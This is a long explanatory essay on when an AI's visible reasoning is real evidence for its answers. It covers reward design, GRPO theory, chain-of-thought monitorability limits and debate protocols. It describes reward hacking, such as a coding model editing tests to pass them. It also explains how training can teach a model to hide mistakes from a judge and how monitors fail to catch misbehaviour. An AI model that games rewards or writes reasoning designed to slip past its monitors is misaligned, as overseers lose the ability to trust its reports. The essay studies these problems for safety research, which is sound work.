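# When an AI's Visible Reasoning Stops Being Evidence That Its Answer Is Right

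## What visible reasoning can show about an answer

Visible reasoning is the working that an AI language model writes out, either before its answer or as part of it. People read it much as a teacher reads a student's worked solution. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. A teacher who has not solved it cannot tell from the answers alone whether 47 or 53 is right. If a student writes that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, that 6 numbers are in both groups, and that 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, the teacher can check each claim separately. If another student's working ends in 33 + 20 = 53, the teacher can see that the student forgot to subtract the 6 numbers counted twice.

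The steps a language model writes out raise confidence in its answer because a reader can check them, and because a false derivation is usually harder to produce than a false answer. A convincing false derivation needs a mistake that someone reading line by line will miss, while a false answer can be any wrong number.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to take a model's working seriously. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, and some problems need a chain of steps whose length nobody can fix in advance. By writing down intermediate results and reading them back, the model gains as many steps as it writes. So on hard problems the working may well be part of how the model reaches the answer. The text may still describe the computation inaccurately or contain incorrect steps.

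### The evidence ratio

Sound-looking reasoning should raise confidence in an answer only to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. The evidence ratio measures this by dividing the share of right answers that come with sound-looking reasoning by the share of wrong answers that do. A ratio of 1 means that sound-looking reasoning is no evidence that the answer is right.

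An invented example shows how the ratio can collapse. A model gives 1,000 answers, and 600 are right. Its developer then trains it in a way that makes its reasoning look better without changing its answers.

| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with sound-looking reasoning | 540 of 600 (90%) | 588 of 600 (98%) |
| Wrong answers with sound-looking reasoning | 80 of 400 (20%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
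| Evidence ratio | 4.5 | 1.09 |
| Share of sound-looking answers that are right | 540 of 620 (87%) | 588 of 948 (62%) |

The reader starts with odds of 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1, that an answer is right, and multiplies them by the ratio. Before the training, good-looking reasoning raises the odds to 6.75 to 1, and the reader's confidence from 60% to 87%. After the training, it raises the odds only to about 1.63 to 1, and confidence to 62%. Someone who inspected only the right answers would think the training had helped, because more of them now come with good-looking reasoning. Bad-looking reasoning is still a warning sign after the training, since only 12 of the 52 answers that have it are right, but it is now too rare to be of much use.

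The ratio also depends on the reader. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models wrote to difficult physics questions, and labelled the first false step, if any, in each. They then asked eight models whether each solution contained an error. One of the eight, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written a third of the solutions. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no error in 96% of the clean solutions and 27% of the flawed ones, so a clean solution was about 3.5 times as likely to pass. Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model, passed 38% and 32%, a ratio of about 1.2. These figures compare clean with flawed solutions, not right with wrong answers, but most of the flawed solutions ended in a wrong answer.

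Human readers did not do much better than the weaker model in one study. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed high-school graduates answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, while people who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. The researchers conclude that such reasoning is "persuasive but not informative". That seems too harsh, since people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The improvement was small, though. An accepted answer had about a 58% chance of being right when the reasoning was shown, compared with 53% when it wasn't, and these estimates are rough because each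 group had only 25 people.

### Four questions about a worked answer

A reader who finds a piece of reasoning convincing may be judging that the answer is right, that the reasoning is valid, that the model relied on it, or only that it is easy to follow. Reasoning is valid here if its steps are correct and together establish the answer. Reliance is how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote, and legibility is how well a reader can follow that reasoning. For any two of these four judgements, one can be true when the other is false.

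A right answer can come with invalid reasoning. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 right answers came with a false step. Most of these errors did little harm because the solution later corrected them, they concerned a side remark, or the result happened not to depend on them. In two cases, however, no valid argument remained. Part of one question was whether the resonance frequency in a model of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The solution gave "down" because the amplitude falls, but the resonance frequency falls because the mute adds mass. Two cases in 237 are too few to show how common this is. Valid reasoning by definition establishes a right answer, though that answer may differ from the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

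Reliance is no guarantee of a right answer either. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, a 2026 study of *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*

Researchers edited the reasoning of four Qwen3 models, replacing the right answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of the answers that had been right became wrong, although the models still had the full evidence. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes other work in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant text before their answers, and the answers were still accurate.

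Validity and reliance are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse. A model might recall the answer to a well-known problem and then write out a textbook proof that is valid but that it did not use to reach the answer. This hardly matters to a reader who can check every line, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model reached it, but it matters a good deal to a reader who cannot check every line or who wants to predict what the model will do on the next problem. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test of reliance, which is to change a step that ought to affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. A model can pass this test even if the step it relies on is false.

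Legibility is separate from whether an answer is right or the reasoning behind it is valid. A clear argument can lead to a wrong answer and still be useful. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones, including reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The weaker models recovered the right answer more often when the reasoning came from a model whose working was generally easy to continue, though some of the "wrong" reasoning may have contained only formatting errors. Flawed reasoning can also be easy to follow, even though most readers would struggle with a correct proof in an expert's shorthand. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models solved artificial school mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, more than half of the invalid reasoning behind right answers passed every check of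 form and arithmetic, and failed only when a program compared it with the structure of the problem.

A model can rely on reasoning that people cannot read. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists language mixing among the problems the Chinese company DeepSeek met in training its R1 model. A reader who knows only one of the languages cannot follow the reasoning, but the model may still depend on it. Even fluent reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer.

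Readers tend to judge reasoning by whether they accept its answer. When Yeadon and colleagues told their checking models the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged rose by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they improved at flagging right answers with flawed reasoning. When the researchers instead presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, flagging fell 39 points below its level with no answer supplied, so the models were largely checking the conclusion. People show a similar habit. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers' trust followed their agreement with the model's answer, even where the reasoning was flawed.

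### The reasoning trace and the presented explanation

People use "a model's reasoning" to refer to two kinds of text. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the working a reasoning model writes before its answer. A presented explanation is the working the model includes in its answer for the reader. The two differ much like a student's rough work and the final copy the student hands in.

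Many users never see the trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead. This affects what a reader can infer, because an excellent explanation may have no connection with how the model reached its answer. In the same user study, one group read explanations that a different model had written afterward to defend each answer. Readers rated 83% of these as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the actual traces. The group that read these explanations also accepted 58% of the wrong answers, more than any other group.

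A model's explanation can be more useful than its reasoning trace for confirming an answer, just as a mathematician wants a proof and has little use for forty pages of abandoned attempts. The trace is the natural place to find out what the model was doing, provided that the model relied on it.

### How training scores reasoning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the score depends on is therefore very important.

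An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. In the divisibility problem, "47" earns full marks and "53" earns nothing, whatever the working. When a program can check the answer, outcome rewards are easy to compute and hard to dispute. However, the violin solution would score as well as a correct derivation, and a valid solution scores nothing if the answer key is wrong.

A process reward depends on the steps of the reasoning. In the divisibility problem, a grader might give marks for each correct count and deduct marks for each wrong one. A program can grade steps that are sums or formal logic, but most reasoning is in ordinary language, so someone has to decide whether a step is good.

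During training, a judge usually scores the AI's outputs. The judge is a person or another model, and its approval becomes the training score. Because the score depends on what the judge recognises, a mistaken step that it misses scores as high as a correct one, and training makes similar steps more common.

A monitor is a model that reads reasoning or actions to detect a stated property, such as cheating. The developer can use its verdict to block an action or alert a person. Once the developer uses the verdict as a training score, the monitor becomes a judge, even if the model and its instructions haven't changed.

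Reward hacking is earning a high training score without doing the intended task. In a standard example, a coding model is asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, but it edits the tests instead. This looks like success to anyone who sees only the score.

### Catching misbehaviour and confirming an answer

The example of the edited tests also shows that people read traces to detect misbehavior, which is a different task from checking answers. One sentence planning to change the tests is enough for a monitor to flag the trace, however muddled the rest may be, whereas confirming a proof requires every necessary step to hold. A trace with no incriminating sentence can still contain an invalid argument, and a model can behave badly while finding a valid one.

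Much of the research measures the first use. A 2025 position paper by Korbak and others, for instance, proposed reading traces for signs of an intention to misbehave. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and includes mistakes among the things to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a technical report by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses a narrower definition, in which an AI agent is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

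The usual tests reflect that narrower aim. In one, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses, researchers add something that changes the model's answer, then check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the trace alone. Another test measures faithfulness, or how accurately a trace reflects the computation behind an answer. A second model sees an answer with its trace and predicts what the first model will answer when the question changes slightly. The score is how much the trace improves the prediction. Neither test measures whether the reasoning is valid, so a model with consistently bad reasoning could do well on both.

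High scores on such tests are encouraging for oversight, but they do not give the evidence ratio for right and wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also points out that a monitor may fail even when the trace is faithful, because the task may be too hard for the monitor.

### Three pressures on the ratio

Two kinds of reward could weaken the link between sound-looking reasoning and right answers. A reward based only on the final answer gives the model no direct incentive to write correct or readable steps, so right answers may come with reasoning that is wrong or that nobody can follow. A reward for a judge's approval mainly affects the wrong answers. It favours whatever the judge finds convincing, and if that includes well-presented mistakes, more of the wrong answers will come with reasoning that looks sound.

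The remaining pressure is the model's deliberate shaping of the reasoning it shows. "Deliberate" here means that the model adapts its reasoning to an instruction or a likely reader, whether or not it consciously intends to. Researchers measure this ability as controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on instruction while still doing the task. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report that RL and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. They call it an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that can shape its reasoning on instruction may not do so unprompted, but a reader who sees only the finished text can't easily tell whether it did.

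## What theory predicts when answers or reasoning are rewarded

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, but it can still favour valid reasoning indirectly. If valid reasoning reaches right answers more often than invalid reasoning, it receives more reward on average, and training makes it more common. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem along these lines in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. "Verifiable rewards" are outcome rewards that a program can compute. The theorem concerns GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the RL method DeepSeek used to train R1, and depends on a condition that can fail.

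### The theorem on answer-only reward

GRPO scores each response to a problem against the model's other responses to the same problem. The model writes a group of responses, say 16, and each earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

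Let p be the share of responses whose reasoning is valid. Valid reasoning reaches a rewarded answer with probability α, and invalid reasoning does so with probability β. α can be below 1 because the answer key may be wrong or the checking program may reject a right answer in an unusual format. β is above 0 because invalid reasoning sometimes ends in the right answer, for instance when two errors cancel.

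The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group the actual average is close to this, so a response with valid reasoning has an expected advantage of (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. For invalid reasoning it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives:

- valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- invalid reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

When rewards are 0 or 1, σ equals √(μ(1 − μ)). Since p, 1 − p and σ are all positive, which kind of reasoning training favours depends only on the sign of α − β. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, because a model trained on a vast amount of text should be more likely to reach a right answer from correct steps than from incorrect ones. They conclude that p rises during training.

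| | α | β | p | Expected advantage, valid | Expected advantage, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning pays better | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.72 | −0.48 |
| A shortcut pays better | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Almost no difference | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.4 | +0.025 | −0.016 |

In the top row, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 and σ is about 0.498. The advantage of valid reasoning is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.498, or about 0.72.

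The middle row shows the opposite result. This could happen if the answer key repeats a common mistake, so that a careful derivation often fails to match it while a familiar but wrong formula usually does. Training then makes valid reasoning rarer while raising the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold, and that training could reinforce incorrect reasoning when it doesn't.

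When α and β are nearly equal, as in the bottom row, the push towards valid reasoning is about thirty times weaker than in the top row. The theorem assumes a large group, and that assumption matters most here. In a group of 16, chance differences in average reward between valid and invalid responses would typically be about twelve times as large as the true difference of 0.02, so invalid reasoning would earn the higher average reward in nearly half the groups. Valid reasoning should still gain over a very long training run, but its share may drift at random over a run of realistic length.

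*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same algebra for unreliable answer checkers, such as incomplete sets of software tests. The direction of training depends on the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The model improves when this difference is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and is taken over by bad responses when it is below zero. In experiments on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. The result helps explain the theorem about reasoning, because an answer check is in effect an unreliable test for valid reasoning, with α as its true-positive rate and β as its false-positive rate.

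### What the theorem does not promise about a single answer

GRPO doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. In the top row of the table, every response with a right answer has an advantage of about +0.92 and every response with a wrong answer about −1.08, whatever the reasoning. Valid reasoning averages +0.72 only because 90% of it ends in a right answer. A third of the right answers in that example come with invalid reasoning (0.18 of the 0.54), and training reinforces them as strongly as right answers with valid reasoning. A right answer from this model therefore doesn't establish that the reasoning that came with it is valid.

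The theorem also treats all invalid reasoning as one category, so its condition can hold at first even when a shortcut will later displace valid reasoning. Suppose the invalid 60% of responses in the top row are made up of 10% that use a shortcut that always earns the reward and 50% whose reasoning earns it only 16% of the time. β still averages 0.3, so the condition holds and the share of valid reasoning rises at first. But the shortcut has an expected advantage of +0.92, so it grows faster than valid reasoning. Once training has removed most of the weak reasoning, nearly all the remaining invalid reasoning uses the shortcut. β is then close to 1, which is above α, and the shortcut starts to displace valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as accidental links between bad reasoning and right answers weaken, which is plausible for lucky guesses but not for a shortcut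 that always works.

There is some evidence that averages hide this kind of variation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used weak but better-than-chance software tests as training rewards. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed, which fell in one of the three families examined and stayed flat in the other two. Yet close to half of the reward given to wrong programs went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated on tasks that could have been identified in advance.

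The algebra also applies to any feature besides validity that divides responses into two groups, one of which earns more reward. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why R1's responses grew longer during training. If long reasoning reaches right answers more often than short reasoning, GRPO favours length. By the same argument, it would favour mixing languages or private shorthand if these were correlated with right answers, and it does not protect legibility when legibility does not affect the score.

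Finally, the theorem covers only the problems used in training. It does not guarantee that reasoning improves on new problems, which Wen and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

### How invalid reasoning earns the reward

Guessing is the simplest way for β to be high. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random choice is right a quarter of the time. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by reasoning on 10% of attempts and guesses on the rest. It will be right 32.5% of the time, and fewer than a third of its right answers will come from reasoning. A right answer is then poor evidence of valid reasoning, although the theorem still holds because reasoning is still rewarded more often than guessing.

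Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that GRPO can give lucky guesses a lot of weight. The advantage of a right answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right answers in its group. If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. The extra weight makes sense when that answer came from good reasoning, but GRPO gives the same weight to a lucky guess.

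They also examined a standard set of about 7,400 mathematics problems and found that 55.95% have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −10 and 10. By their figures, a random guess is right 4.76% of the time for whole numbers in that range and 0.5% of the time for whole numbers between −100 and 100. The average across the whole set is only about 1.5%. Blind guessing is therefore unlikely to make β large in mathematics with open answers. A more likely cause is reasoning that is nearly right, or a rule of thumb that happens to work on the training problems.

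*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) proves a theorem about such rules of thumb. It assumes that a rule already accounts for the reward on the training problems, so that knowing the proper reasoning would not help predict which answers earn it, and that the rule is much easier to learn than the proper reasoning. Training on outcomes can then settle on a model that uses the rule and has learned nothing further about the proper reasoning. The theorem shows that such a solution exists and earns near-maximal reward, but not that training always finds it.

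On some tasks, training provably finds the proper method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two separate chains of points joined by arrows. The model receives the arrows in a jumbled order and a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the puzzle reliably in one step, but it can by writing down one point after another. It could also earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth along the chain until it reached the end.

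Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training leads a very simple model to follow the chain directly, provided that enough of the training puzzles start near the end of a chain. Without these easy examples, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. The model has a single layer and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. The researchers also report supporting experiments with larger models on mathematics problems. The result shows that rewarding only the answer can produce orderly, checkable reasoning, but the researchers chose this task because it has no quick way to the answer, and many problems in ordinary training sets do have one.

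### How much a trace can tell a monitor

However a model is trained, a monitor can learn from its reasoning trace only what the trace contains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) quantify this limit in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They compare two ideal monitors that make the best possible guess about whether the model's output has some property, such as cheating on a test. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the trace. Reading the trace improves accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the trace and the property, given the prompt.

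Mutual information measures how much, on average, reading the trace changes the probabilities that the ideal monitor gives to the property. It is measured here in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If the trace provides 0.02 nats, reading it can improve accuracy by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

In the proof, an ideal monitor names the most probable label, so its expected accuracy on one case is the probability of that label. Reading the trace can raise this accuracy by no more than the total change in the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that total change to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Averaging the divergence over all prompts and traces gives I.

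The limit is a ceiling and not a forecast. Suppose that half of a model's outputs are cheating, and that each trace moves the ideal monitor from 50% to either 60% or 40%. The trace then provides about 0.02 nats, but accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 points and not 20. (The ceiling is in fact twice as high as it needs to be. Probabilities add up to 1, so one label can gain only what the others lose, which is half of the total change.)

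The gain can also be zero. If 10% of outputs involve cheating and each trace moves the probability to 5% or 15%, the monitor's best guess is "not cheating" with or without the trace. Accuracy does not improve, even though the ceiling on the gain is 17 points. The trace might still help someone decide which outputs to investigate first, because that only requires ranking them by how likely they are to involve cheating.

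A monitor needs much more information for high accuracy than for moderate accuracy. Anwar and colleagues calculate that, for a property that half of the outputs have, even an ideal monitor needs at least 0.119 bits from the trace to reach 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. Perfect accuracy requires 1 bit, so a trace that allows 99% accuracy must contain nearly all the information needed to tell whether an output has the property.

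#### Why information about the output is not enough

A trace can improve the ideal monitor's accuracy only if it contains information about the output, because the monitor checks for a property of the output. However, that information may be unrelated to the property. A coding model's trace might show which sorting method the program will use and what its variables will be called, but not whether the program will tamper with its tests. Anwar and colleagues divide the trace's information about the output into two parts: its information about the property, and what it adds about the output for someone who already knows whether the output has the property. The second part can be large even when the first is zero.

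If a model needs its reasoning trace to produce an output, the trace contains information about that output, but not necessarily about the property the monitor is looking for. This weakens the argument that a model must be revealing its real reasoning when a task is too hard to do without any.

A real monitor also falls short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues identify two sources of error. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict the model's output from the trace, and it would be large if the model wrote in a private code. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to detect the property even when it has predicted the output correctly. For example, a monitor might correctly predict the program the model will write but fail to detect that the program cheats. The two errors add up, so both must be small for the monitor to come close to the ideal.

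Using a copy of the model as its monitor removes the information gap, because the copy interprets the trace exactly as the original does. It does not reduce elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models because those models have little ability to hide their reasoning in a coded form.

Elicitation error matters even more when the property being monitored is whether the answer is right. The ideal monitor has unlimited computing power, so it already knows the right answer to every mathematics problem and needs the trace only to predict which answer the model will give. A human reader can usually see the model's answer but doesn't know whether it is right. A derivation helps that reader if it makes the answer easier to check, but mutual information doesn't measure how easy something is to work out. The ceiling is therefore more useful for catching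 misbehaviour than for confirming answers.

Training can raise or lower *I* because it depends on how the model writes its traces. Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding a related quantity directly, while other developers reward reasoning that satisfies a judge.

### Selecting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge passes 5% of flawed solutions, and a model can't solve a certain problem but can keep writing flawed solutions to it. If the model makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one passes. The judge still passes only 5% of flawed solutions, but someone who sees only a solution that passed is now very likely to see one of the judge's mistakes.

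The judge's approval is much weaker evidence when the model gets many attempts. Suppose the same judge passes 90% of sound solutions and 5% of flawed ones. For a single attempt, a sound solution is 18 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. With 50 attempts, a problem the model can solve almost certainly yields a passing solution, but a problem it can't solve also yields one 92% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.08, so a passing solution is almost no evidence that the model can solve the problem.

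A more accurate judge delays this but does not prevent it. If the judge passes only one flawed solution in a thousand, 50 flawed attempts produce at least one pass about 5% of the time, but 5,000 produce one more than 99% of the time. A second judge helps more if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each pass 5% of flawed solutions independently, both pass a flawed solution only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to about 12%. A second copy of the same judge would add almost no protection because it would miss the same flaws.

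RL picks out the occasional success and also changes what the model writes next. Suppose 5% of a model's flawed solutions contain a well-hidden mistake that the judge always misses, and the other 95% contain an obvious mistake that it always catches. If training makes the hidden kind 100 times as common relative to the obvious kind, the judge's error rate on flawed solutions rises from 5% to about 84%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The original error rate applied to the solutions the model wrote before training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable reward checks, makes the same point about GRPO, which amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

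This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The judge's approval was a good measure of sound reasoning as long as the model was trying only to solve the problem. Once approval becomes the target, the model can gain it either by reasoning better or by making its mistakes harder to see, and no one can tell which from the score alone. If the model can learn to reason better, training may well lead it to do so, and approval will remain informative. The danger is greatest on problems the model can't solve, because it can then raise its score only by being more convincing.

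The law also applies when only the answer is rewarded. The answer then serves as a measure of the reasoning, and a shortcut with a high β can satisfy that measure without the reasoning. One possible defence is to keep training the judge as the model changes, which is the idea behind prover-verifier games. Another is to give the judge an assistant that looks for mistakes.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

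In AI debate, that assistant is a second AI. One AI defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a human judge decides who has won. The human may be unable to follow the whole argument, but the attacker can point to one weak step, which the defender must then break into smaller ones. They repeat this until the dispute is about something simple enough for the human to judge. Because the attacker is rewarded for exposing mistakes, it should soon expose a hidden flaw.

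In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious obstacle, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. They had tested debate on physics questions, with people in all the roles, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater would say the same when attacking a long argument that is entirely correct.

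Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors by running a test for prime numbers and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could also factor the number, and that is far too hard. Splitting the range again only repeats the problem over a smaller range.

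Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool anyone, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. Their physics examples are more worrying because they look like ordinary honest arguments. To build one, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true, which is easy to defend, or accumulated so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. The debater never needs to know which steps are false, so even a full record of the debater's thoughts would not reveal them.

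If exactly one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 50 steps at random will miss it 95% of the time. A correct argument would always pass, so passing the check is almost no evidence that the argument is valid, even though every step the judge looked at was clear and correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that such a check can establish only arguments short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or arguments whose conclusions would be false only if many of their steps were false. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

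### Replies from debate theory

One reply is to stop checking only part of the argument. In a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, the debater writes out the full argument in steps a human could judge, and an honest debater can always win. However, as the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation may be short in terms an AI can use but far too long to write out in terms a human can judge.

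*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability rather than having to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she named its direction correctly.

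Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about 1 point if she does the same in the next round. Her reward is therefore very small. An obfuscated argument no longer helps Alice, because she is now the one who must know where the weak point is.

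The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments. If a conclusion needs all ten claims to be true and Bob gives each an independent 90% chance, the conclusion gets only about a 35% chance, even if every claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of error whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of error. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including true ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

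The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computation must be comparable with Alice's, but the proven bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of claims per round and reaches about a billion for ten claims. The definition of stability has also needed repair. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

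Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) later designed a simpler protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, that works for each individual question. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to the smaller claims, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of them at random to examine further. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the smaller claims, but not which of them is false.

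In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If her conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one she wrongly counted, which corresponds to a stability of 4. If the argument has three levels like this, and each claim branches into 99 more, a single debate catches Alice with a probability of at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates are enough to catch her 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would require judging 970,299 claims.

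If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one false paper among the 50 would overturn the result. Bob would have to check them all, so the protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive. A chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary is sensitive in the same way, so a chain of 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. If a protocol can use human judgement only by asking a person questions, the number of questions must grow as fast as it does in theirs. This is discouraging for visible reasoning, because most mathematical derivations and many chains of reasoning in other subjects depend on every step. In theory, debate can deal with obfuscated arguments efficiently when the evidence is plentiful and overlapping, as it often is in empirical science, but someone or something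 still has to check essentially every line of a long derivation.

All of these results assume that the person judges the simplest claims correctly. If people consistently misjudge certain simple claims, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards them, and the guarantees no longer apply.

### The numbers that theory can't supply

Whether an answer-only reward improves reasoning depends on α and β, and no theorem gives their values. They vary with the model, the problems and the checking program, and they change during training. Estimating β means grading the reasoning behind a sample of answers, which requires a reliable grader. Suppose that 10% of a model's right answers have invalid reasoning, and that the grader catches 70% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the valid ones. It will flag 11.5% of the right answers, which is close to the true 10%, but about two in five of those it flags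 will have valid reasoning.

The judge's error rate is even harder to measure, because it depends on what the model has learned to write. Before training, a developer can measure it on a collection of known mistakes, but training may favour mistakes that the collection doesn't contain. The developer therefore needs to measure how often the judge accepts the trained model's own flawed solutions, which requires a way to identify those flaws without relying on the judge.

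## Small models whose reasoning a program can check

Researchers can reliably check a model's reasoning if they generate the problems with a program. The program records which quantities depend on which, so it can test every step the model writes without a judge deciding whether the step is convincing. The problems are artificial and the models are small, but researchers can count the invalid reasoning traces exactly, which is practically impossible for long traces in ordinary language.

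### The Salt Marsh problem

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues did this for school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used iGSM, a problem generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. Each iGSM problem gives some facts in random order and asks for one quantity. One example has these facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
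- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
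3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The walruses are irrelevant, and the model has to work out for itself that ilea and salivary glands are the manatee's organs.

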